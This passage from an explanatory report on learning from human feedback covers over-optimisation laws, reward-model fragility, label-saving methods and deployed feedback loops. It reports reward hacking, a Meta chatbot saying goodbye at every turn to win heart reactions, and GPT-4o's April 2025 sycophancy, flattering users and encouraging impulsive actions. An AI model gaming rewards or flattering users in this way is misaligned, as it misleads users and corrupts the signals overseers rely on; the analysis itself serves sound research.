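None of this gives a developer a rule for how much training a dataset can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the largest KL divergence the policy may reach, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

They derive this from a simplified problem in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is on average about σ√(2 log m) better than a typical one. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a share p of them is relevant to any given prompt. No policy can expect to do better than the best of these, because the comparisons contain no information about other responses. The KL limit restricts the gain separately, since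 a policy allowed to move by K can be about as selective as picking the best of e^K responses. Together these limits give

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

The researchers also proved that some sets of comparisons allow a policy to come within a constant factor of this limit, even if the judge's answers are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model.

They advise letting K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by only 2.3. If p is 0.01, going from 5,000 comparisons to 50,000 raises the limit on the gain by 22%, from 3.0σ to 3.7σ. Since developers don't know p, the rule is more useful for adjusting an existing limit than for choosing the first one.

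To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, a language model wrote 8,192 responses. The researchers then found the number of responses, n, at which picking by the proxy's score gave the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, they fitted this highest score as a function of M in four ways:

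| Assumed growth of the highest gold score | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The test clearly shows diminishing returns, but it can't distinguish the predicted law from log M for this proxy. Results for the larger proxies with error-free labels favoured the predicted law. When the researchers made about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking, the law still explained around 95% of the variation for the smallest proxy.

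The test supports the law's account of the peak's height, but the advice about K concerns the peak's location, which the researchers didn't examine in their fits. Instead of training policies, they used best-of-n and a reweighting of stored responses that imitates ideal training with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a limit based on best-of-n might stop reinforcement learning far too early. The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, from 2 prompts to 1,000, so the benefit may have come partly from more varied prompts.

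### Old reward models and new policies

A reward model that worked well for the policy it was trained alongside can also fail with a different one. Ibarz and colleagues saw this when they froze their Atari reward models. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examines what makes this failure more likely.

They taught a simulated cheetah to run using 2,000 comparisons from a simulated judge. They kept that number fixed but varied the policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. Then they froze each reward model and trained new policies on it from scratch, 50 for each length of training. The original policies did better when they trained longer, but the new policies did worse.

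The researchers' explanation is that a policy that trains longer between questions soon runs well, so nearly all the comparisons show good running. Few cover the stage between flailing and running, which a new policy has to pass through. This is the reverse of the Pong failure of 2017, where all the comparisons showed an unskilled player. A reward model for training new policies apparently needs comparisons from the whole course of learning.

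In a small grid world, averaging five reward models was much more reliable than using one. Every new policy did at least as well as the original with the average, while with a single reward model some did substantially better and almost as many did substantially worse. Separate reward models tend to make different mistakes about places the first policy rarely visited, and averaging reduces them. In another grid world, training the first policy for longer did not harm new ones, so the cheetah result may not be general.

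Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found something similar with language models. RewardBench 2 scores reward models by how often they identify the best of four responses. They trained the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1. The table leaves out three reward models that scored very badly on the benchmark.

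| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column. The three reward models built on Llama were the best at picking from 16 responses, but the policy learned very little from them. This is surprising, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same base model. The reason may be that picking from 16 responses keeps the policy close to its starting point, whereas PPO can move it to responses on which the reward model is unreliable. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives some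 support to this explanation. In its experiments, the policy learned poorly from reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on its own, and these reward models tended to cause reward hacking.

Developers therefore can't safely choose a reward model by its benchmark score alone, or assume that the one they used for their last model will work for the next. Malik and colleagues recommend taking the method used to train a good reward model and applying it to one's own model.

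### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

In these experiments, the gold model's score is the true reward by definition, so it can't be wrong. Real judges can approve of something that isn't what they want, as people did when a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object. Gao and colleagues call this difference the main limitation of their work. In their riddle example, the proxy picked an answer about potholes from 30,000 responses, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge". This counts as an improvement in the experiment, though most people would disagree.

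A gold model is also more consistent than people, which can hide over-optimisation. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of responses, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the results, and had people judge the trained versions. The share of responses that people preferred to a reference model's rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The researchers then repeated the experiment with two simulated judges:

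- A pool of 13 differently prompted language models, with a quarter of their answers reversed at random for training, produced the same rise and fall.
- GPT-4 with a single prompt produced no fall at all.

GPT-4's answers matched the majority view of three people 65% of the time, about as often as an individual person's did (66%). By that measure GPT-4 was a good substitute for a person, but anyone relying on it would have greatly overestimated how long training could safely continue. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent human answers make the reward model less accurate, which strengthens over-optimisation. Over-optimisation still occurred with the perfectly consistent gold model used by Gao's team, so consistency doesn't always prevent it. But the peaks in gold-model experiments may well come later than they would with human judges.

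Over-optimisation also occurs when a program, rather than another neural network, measures the policy's performance. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) uses arithmetic puzzles whose answers a program can check. The policy's accuracy kept improving when it trained on the program's checks, but soon began to fall when it trained on a learned reward model.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, replaced the gold model with real human ratings. They used collections of texts that several people had rated, such as summaries and translations, and predicted how much the average human rating would rise if a program favoured texts with high proxy scores. Their formula is A · d + B · d², where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. This is the best-of-n formula with α = A and β = −B, and it predicted the ratings of new texts better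 than a version without the second term. When they trained a language model with DPO, the gain was only about half of what ideal reweighting would give at the same KL divergence. That gain was measured by a reward model, not by people. The formula covers only the beginning of the curve, up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and picking the better of two responses already gives 0.19.

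## Language-model experiments on needing fewer human labels

New comparisons can postpone over-optimisation, but each comparison of texts may cost a dollar or more. Researchers have tried to manage with fewer human answers by having a program choose better questions or having a language model answer some of them.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) combined better questions with very frequent updates. Their program matched ordinary training on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. A simulated judge gave all the answers, so nobody knows yet whether the reduction would be as large with people.

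### Updating after every 64 answers

The team works at Google DeepMind and trained Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters. Its most efficient algorithm, information-directed exploration, repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, 100 small neural networks predict the chance that the judge prefers one response to the other. The program sends the judge the pair for which these predictions vary most.
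3. The reward model and the 100 networks learn from the 64 answers.
4. The policy trains on the pair the judge saw, and on the responses with the highest and lowest scores from the updated reward model.
5. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of another 64 prompts. No judge sees these. The policy trains on the best against the worst and the second best against the second worst, according to the reward model.

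The judge sees 128 of the 2,048 responses in each cycle, or about 6%.

The 100 networks share the main body of the reward model, so together they add less than 5% to its size. Each one is the sum of two parts, one that keeps its random starting values and one that learns from the judge's answers. The random parts make the predictions differ for responses unlike any the judge has compared. As the judge compares more responses of a similar kind, the learning parts compensate for the random ones and the predictions for those responses converge. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used the same measure of disagreement to choose questions in robot tasks, with only three reward models, and got mixed results.

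In one prompt, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The networks' predictions differed least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They differed most for "positive" and "Neutral", where the judge's choice shows which reading of the comment is right.

Frequent updates had a known problem. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Developers could go back to a version from before the collapse or train more slowly, but both remedies gave worse results than the one Asghari and colleagues found, a small constant ε that they call an affirmative nudge. When the policy trains on a response, the strength and direction of the push are

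p − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the judge prefers this response to the other one in its pair. Suppose p is 0.7 for response A and 0.3 for response B. Without the nudge, training pushes A up by 0.2 and B down by 0.2. With an ε of 0.05 (an invented value), it pushes A up by 0.25 and B down by only 0.15.

This probably helps because lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others, and nothing controls which ones. Rafailov and colleagues saw this happen with DPO. The nudge slightly reinforces whatever the policy actually writes, which should make such uncontrolled shifts less likely.

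The algorithm also computes the KL penalty against a running average of the policy's recent versions, rather than the starting model, as is usual. The policy can therefore move far from the starting model, provided it moves gradually. This makes sense only if judgements of its latest responses keep arriving.

### Four algorithms and one judge

To find out what the frequent updates and the choice of questions contributed, the team compared four algorithms with similar reward models and update rules:

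| Algorithm | Responses the judge compares | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting model | After all the answers are in |
| Periodic | Two from the latest policy | From scratch after every 25,600 answers |
| Online | Two of sixteen from the current policy, at random | After every 64 answers |
| Information-directed exploration | The two of sixteen with the most disagreement | After every 64 answers |

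All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration did best. The tenfold reduction in labels is from the first row to the last, so it combines the effects of fresh judgements, frequent updates, the nudge and better questions. Versions that updated the policy directly, without a reward model, were not competitive.

The offline policy also wrote new responses during training, as in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. The periodic policy's advantage therefore comes mainly from new judgements rather than new responses.

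The judge was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues chose a model much larger than the policy so that the judge's preferences would be complex, as people's are. Like the Stochastic judge in B-Pref, the judge followed the Bradley–Terry model, so its errors had exactly the form that the learning program assumed.

The same judge produced the win rates. It compared each trained policy's response with the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts, and the win rate is its average preference for the trained policy. If this judge slightly overrates confident or long answers, a program that learns its preferences ten times as fast also learns that fault ten times as fast, and the fault raises its win rate. Experiments with gold reward models have the same limitation. A sample problem about walking speeds gives some evidence of real improvement,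 because the efficient policy found the right answer, 50 km, while the offline policy concluded that none of the options was correct. One example isn't enough to show that the policy improved overall, but having people compare the final policies would be a fairly small test, needing perhaps a thousand judgements.

At a dollar per comparison, the saving would be about $180,000. Fewer labels lead to faster correction only if labellers are available while the model trains, because the program has to wait for each batch, and 20,000 answers in batches of 64 make 313 batches. With 64 labellers on duty who each took two minutes per answer, the judging would take about ten and a half hours. If one batch arrived each week, it would take about six years. Offline training needs ten times as many answers, but they can all be delivered at once.

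### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million comparisons with their algorithm would match a billion offline ones. This is a projection, and nobody has run either experiment. It comes from fitting a curve to the win rates of each algorithm:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n comparisons, and a and b are fitted separately for each algorithm. The win rate is 50% at n = a, and each tenfold increase in comparisons divides the losses by 10^b.

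Under this formula, an algorithm's advantage over another grows with n if it has the larger b. When the efficient algorithm goes from 20,000 comparisons to a million, a 50-fold increase, the number the offline algorithm needs to match it goes from 200,000 to a billion, a 5,000-fold increase. The efficient algorithm's b must therefore be about 2.2 times as large, since 50^2.2 is roughly 5,000.

The projection's main weakness is its assumption that the offline curve keeps its shape for 5,000 times as many comparisons as the experiment used. The formula also assumes that every algorithm approaches a win rate of 100%. Offline comparisons cover only the starting model's responses, so offline training may well level off at a lower win rate. In that case, no number of offline comparisons would match the efficient algorithm, and the ratio would be meaningless. The projection is a reason to try a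 much larger experiment, but the tenfold saving is the better result to quote.

### Smaller gains and a failure to find any

According to Asghari and colleagues, active methods reduced the number of human labels needed by a factor of two to five in earlier studies. In other recent experiments, the reduction ranged from a factor of six to none.

DEPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, changes what the policy writes by giving it a bonus for responses whose differences past comparisons have covered poorly, so that later comparisons cover them better. After three rounds of training with a reward model as judge, DEPO won 74.1% of comparisons with the starting model on prompts like those in training, while ordinary online DPO won 72.5%. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions with a different judge, DEPO scored 41.6 and DPO 36.1. The gain was larger with the judge the policy had not trained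 on, which is encouraging. When test cases decided which of two programs was better, DEPO solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty coding problems and DPO 14.5%. All methods had the same number of rounds, so these figures show better results from a similar amount of feedback but don't measure how many labels DEPO would save.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) estimates the reward model's uncertainty without training many networks. It measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights in the model's last layer change. If changing some combination of weights hardly affects the loss, the answers so far leave that combination uncertain. The program picks one promising response and then a rival, which may be another strong response or one whose chance of winning is very uncertain. A setting from 0 to 1 controls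 the balance between these two kinds of rival.

The test used a very small language model (70 million parameters) and a simulated judge. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7% of new choices correctly with the best setting and 56.1% with random questions. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. The second result comes from a single run in which random questions gave lower accuracy than they had with less data, so chance or unstable training may have widened the gap. The evaluation covered only the reward model, not a policy trained on it.

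The comparisons that work best for training a reward model may work poorly for training a policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 language models to each of about 60,000 prompts, and tested rules for choosing which two responses to each prompt a judge should compare. The judge was also a language model. The resulting comparisons were used to fine-tune a policy with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the gains in points on a 100-point scale. The policy's gain is an average over four tests, and the reward model's gain is measured on RewardBench 2.

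| Pair chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two that are probably among the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| One probably strong, one probably weak | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| A large model's response over a small model's, with no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Labeling the most uncertain pairs produced worse policies than labeling random pairs. Pairs with a large gap in quality worked far better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 of these pairs to perform as well as reward models trained on the full original dataset.

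This fits quite well with the DeepMind result. Asghari and colleagues used uncertain pairs to train the reward model, then trained the policy largely on the responses that model scored best and worst. DPO has to use the judged pairs both to learn the reward and to train the policy.

The rule in the last row of the table always prefers the larger model's response. It needs no judge, yet it gave the highest policy score. Much of that score came from AlpacaEval 2, and the rule did much worse with two other training methods. Still, the result suggests that these tests partly measure general competence, which a policy can copy from a larger model without learning anything about people's preferences.

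*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found no consistent benefit from choosing questions actively rather than at random. The active method picked prompts on which the policy's responses were most uncertain, then pairs of responses with the largest difference in estimated reward. It was tested with DPO on four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, including GPT-5 models. Win rates were no better than with random pairs, and each cycle of questions and updates took about 20 times as long.

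The policy wrote all the responses in this study, so large gaps in quality may have been harder to find than among responses from 30 different models. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are so informative that a pair picked at random is nearly as useful as one picked by an active method. They tested only one active method, and it had no separate reward model, which Asghari and colleagues found essential.

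They also found that, with a small, weak reward model as judge, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 points. This matters for every study that relies on win rates. Active selection prevented some of these drops. On the harmlessness task, Gemma 2B lost an average of 12.4 points with random pairs, because some runs failed badly, and only 0.4 with selected pairs. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

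*Reviving The Classics* (2025) reports that its methods for choosing reward-model comparisons worked better with small batches, which again means waiting for answers more often. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), two language models trained on the same three sets of selected comparisons got markedly different results. A set that suits one model may therefore suit its successor poorly, so developers may lose part of the saving in labels when they switch.

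### Sending people the hard cases

The second way to save labels is to let a language model answer the easy questions. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, started from two public datasets, 161,000 pairs of responses in conversations and 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Their method needs a way to find the language model's mistakes without knowing the right answers:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair according to written instructions.
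2. A reward model learns from these labels and then scores the same pairs. The program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
3. The program trusts labels with strong agreement. It reverses labels with very strong disagreement, since they contradict a pattern that runs through the rest of the data.
4. People label some of the doubtful pairs between these extremes, starting next to the reversed ones.
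5. A new reward model trains on the trusted labels and on the human ones, which count four times. The program ranks the pairs again and returns to step 3.

The researchers ran this on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. On conversations, accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% when humans labeled 6% of the dataset (about 9,700 labels). On summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% (about 6,500). The same number of human labels on random pairs improved accuracy only slightly.

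The human labels needed extra weight to make much difference. In a test with a weaker labeller, GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy on conversations from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the extra weight and the removal of doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels. A few thousand corrections evidently have little effect if the errors they contradict remain in the training data.

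Collecting the human labels over several rounds improved results by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting them all at once, but smaller batches brought no clear benefit. Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches to save waiting time, which suits ordinary labelling contracts far better than the 313 batches of the DeepMind method. Using so few batches is possible because the responses came from fixed datasets, so no policy was changing while people answered.

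The claim that this matches full human labelling needs a qualification. The "human" answers came from the existing datasets, not from new participants, and the researchers had changed many of them. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label the model disagreed with, which was 25% for conversations and 20% for summaries. The original human labels agree with the resulting labels 75% and 80% of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-4o's labels led to correct predictions.

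To test how useful the labels were, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, compared each model's responses with those of a model trained only to imitate good responses. The table shows how often each DPO-trained model won.

| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
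| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, corrected | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF did better than labels from people alone, perhaps because its final reward model smoothed out inconsistent answers. Correcting the human labels had a similar effect. For a developer who would otherwise pay people to label everything, the fairest comparison is with the original, uncorrected labels, and RLTHF's advantage over those is even larger. But the targeted human answers RLTHF used were also corrected, and real people would have to label the hardest pairs without that help. Xu and colleagues expect people to make fewer mistakes when they have less to label. This is plausible, but only a test with new labellers could show whether it offsets the difficulty of those pairs.

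### AI labels compared with human ones

On the original datasets, training on GPT-4o's labels and training on human labels gave results within two points of each other. This agrees with earlier research. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that human evaluators had no significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback, for either summaries or helpful conversation.

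Human and AI feedback can produce equal results on average but contain different kinds of error. The same survey describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as consistent but biased. More labels tend to average out the noise but not the bias.

Developers can correct such a bias if people label a sample of the same pairs. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. People also judge 1,000 of these pairs and prefer the longer answer in 58% of them, while the AI prefers it in 69%. The AI's rate is 11 points too high on the sample, so a better estimate of people's rate on the whole set is 59%. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and Zhang, 2026) builds a correction of this kind into DPO and reports results close to those from training only on clean labels. Its method also reweights the data when the responses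 people judged differ in kind from those in training. As with other reweighting methods, people still have to judge new samples as the policy changes.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI labels more directly in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained reward models on existing public comparisons that had been checked in different ways. Checking by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while checking by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples that people had labelled improved their result by 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language models did poorly partly because the ones they used may not have been capable enough, so stronger models might do better now.

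The human advantage depended heavily on how people worked. In a separate test, the same annotators checked three comparable sets of data:

| What annotators had | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | +3.2 |

The three sets started out up to 0.6 points apart, so the gain from unaided judgement is too small to distinguish from chance. People did much better when they looked up facts and had code run before deciding. Such labels must take far longer than a quick choice between two texts, so reducing the number needed matters more.

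Liu and colleagues built a set of about a million pairs with human help over eight rounds of labelling, then expanded it to 26 million with no further human work. At one comparison a minute, 26 million would take one person more than 200 years of full-time work. During this expansion, if the current reward model agreed with an existing label, the program accepted the label without consulting an AI judge. As in RLTHF, the process is therefore least likely to catch a wrong label when the reward model makes the same mistake.

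### Faster oversight or less of it

When a method chooses better questions, people still give every answer, at least in the intended use. But if a tenth of the answers can change a policy by the same amount, people see less of its behaviour as it changes. Developers can use the saving to judge each stage of training more carefully, which improves oversight, or to train further on the same number of answers, which mainly makes training cheaper.

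There is a good case that using an AI model to judge responses speeds up oversight. An AI judge can label a new policy's responses within hours, while hiring people to do it might take weeks. People can then spend several minutes on each difficult case, where their judgement seems to add most. They also still set the standard. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes AI feedback as following a "constitution", a set of principles written by people, and as a way to reach tasks too hard for human feedback. Human feedback depends on people recognising good work, which becomes less certain as the work gets harder. Asghari and colleagues propose that an AI explain why one response is better and a person check the explanation.

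The opposing view is that people aren't overseeing the 93% of cases they never see. RLTHF sends people the pairs on which the AI's labels fit the general pattern badly. If the AI is wrong in a consistent way, its wrong labels form that pattern, so the reward model learns them and the program treats those pairs as easy instead of sending them to people. Human labels can also be replaced entirely. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) passes the uncertain cases to a stronger language model instead of to people. That model costs much more to run than a reward model, so developers have a reason to limit its use too.

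Part of the disagreement is about what human labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for them: extension, evidence and authority. If these roles are taken at face value, a sufficiently accurate model can fill the first two, which are extending the developers' own judgement to more cases and providing evidence about which response is better. In the third, annotators' answers count because people have the authority to decide how these systems behave, so correctly predicting an answer does not replace asking for it.

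Accuracy is the more pressing concern when correcting a changing policy, and the evidence supports letting models do most of the labelling as long as people also check cases that look easy. RLTHF includes such a check, but on fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, or at most about 160 conversations. If 1% of the trusted labels were wrong in some important way, 160 random checks would have a one-in-five chance of missing all of them. People would need to check about 3,000 trusted labels to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one in a thousand. Those checks and the 9,700 targeted labels would together cover less than 8% of the dataset, but people would have to repeat the checks whenever the policy began to write something new.

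## Observation of deployed systems that learn from users

People who use a product every day give feedback on its current model's output, so the company doesn't have to hire labellers to get it. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, keep or delete suggested code, and complain about bad answers. Meta, OpenAI and the code-editor company Cursor have all trained models on such reactions. Their accounts show how quickly feedback can change a system outside the laboratory, though nearly all the figures come from the companies.

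### What a user's reaction records

A paid labeller has to compare two responses to the same prompt, while a user normally sees one response and usually doesn't react to it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart ("Love") reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. An event this rare carries at most 0.011 bits per message, so it takes at least about 88 messages to match the one bit of a perfect comparison. With millions of users, a company can still collect a lot of information this way.

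The larger problem is that users' reactions depend on more than the response. In a comparison, both responses answer the same prompt, but reactions come from different conversations, where one user may be in a good mood and another may be asking about something unpleasant. Meta's users, for example, rarely gave hearts to refusals, even when refusing was right. But users know what they wanted and often find out whether an answer worked, while labellers can only guess at both. Han and colleagues also argue that labellers who follow a company's guidelines may not share users' priorities.

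Companies turn users' reactions into rewards either by training a model to predict the reactions or by using them directly. Meta trained a reward model to predict heart reactions, so that it could score responses no user had seen. OpenAI doesn't say exactly how it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in 2025, but it scored responses written during training, so it presumably also used a model that predicted ratings. Cursor's code completion system computes the reward directly from whether the user accepts a suggestion. It has no reward model that could become outdated, but the company has to show users each new version to find out how good it is.

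### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million messages, chosen so that 10% had hearts. It seemed very accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to get hearts, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate at which users gave hearts.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

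| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

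Users gave the most hearts to the most distorted of the three versions, so collecting more hearts would not have corrected it quickly. The researchers discovered the goodbyes by reading responses, and they limited the problem by lowering the weight on hearts.

### A reward model that is a month old

Meta's entertainment chatbots show how quickly a product's reward model can become outdated. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. It aimed to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters.

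The team tried training on users' reactions but found them too noisy to be the main reward, so it used paid annotators' comparisons instead. It used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes only to help select training examples.

The annotators either judged the last response in an existing conversation or chatted with a character themselves. The table shows how often a reward model predicted their choices in each new batch, before and after the team added that batch to the training data.

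| Batch | Existing conversations, before | After | Annotators' own chats, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

A reward model only about a month old did little better than chance on the annotators' own chats. This may be partly because the policy had changed, but the batches could also have differed in their characters or topics. Another test suggests that recent conversations help. The team trained the same starting model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones, and prompts from the latest version led to 10.6% more use per active user.

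The twelfth version shows what can happen when training optimizes too hard against such a reward model. On conversations from users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate for any version. On conversations from internal testing, the rate was only 43.7%, and use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. This limit is based largely on one failure, but it is a practical way to stop training before the true reward starts to fall. The next three versions did better.

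### ChatGPT in April 2025

The best-known failure of training on users' ratings happened at OpenAI. An update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's account makes it possible to follow the response day by day:

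- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update.
- **Friday 25 April:** The release was complete. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- **Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April:** Staff watched early use and read feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.
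- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The loop time was therefore about three days for the first partial correction and five for the full one. This is fast for a company with 500 million weekly users, a figure from OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. GPT-4o had received only five major updates in the previous year.

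Staff made both corrections, first by writing a new instruction and then by going back to an old model, without having the system learn from more ratings. Further training on the same kind of ratings would probably have made the flattery worse, since OpenAI believes that ratings helped cause it.

### How a new reward weakened an old one

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

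OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest response scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 15% of the total, the honest response scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.645. If they count for 30%, the flattering response scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68. The honest response still leads by 0.2 on the main reward, but the difference in predicted ratings now outweighs that lead. Two changes that each shift the weighting by 15 percentage points toward ratings could pass separate tests and still reverse the ranking together.

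Willison (2025), commenting on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first statement describes ratings as a normal part of training, so the new element may have been only a separate reward based on them.

The explanation is plausible and fits what happened with Meta's hearts, but it is still an early assessment. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without the new reward, which would show how much of the flattery came from ratings. The company says memory made flattery worse in some cases.

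### Why good test results misled OpenAI

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of responses, and how much people used ChatGPT, and the results were good.

This is unsurprising, because the test used much the same kind of evidence as the new reward. A model trained to get higher ratings should get them, whether by helping users or by flattering them. To tell the two apart, OpenAI needed a measure that flattery couldn't improve. It did not test for sycophancy before release, though its written principles for the model included avoiding it.

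Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model felt slightly off. Managers weighed this impression against favourable numbers from users and released the model. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and four said users in the A/B test were more likely to return every day.

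In either version, OpenAI had a relevant human judgement before the release and gave it less weight than the users' reactions, so the problem wasn't slow feedback. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when an A/B test looks good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

### Users who wanted the warmth back

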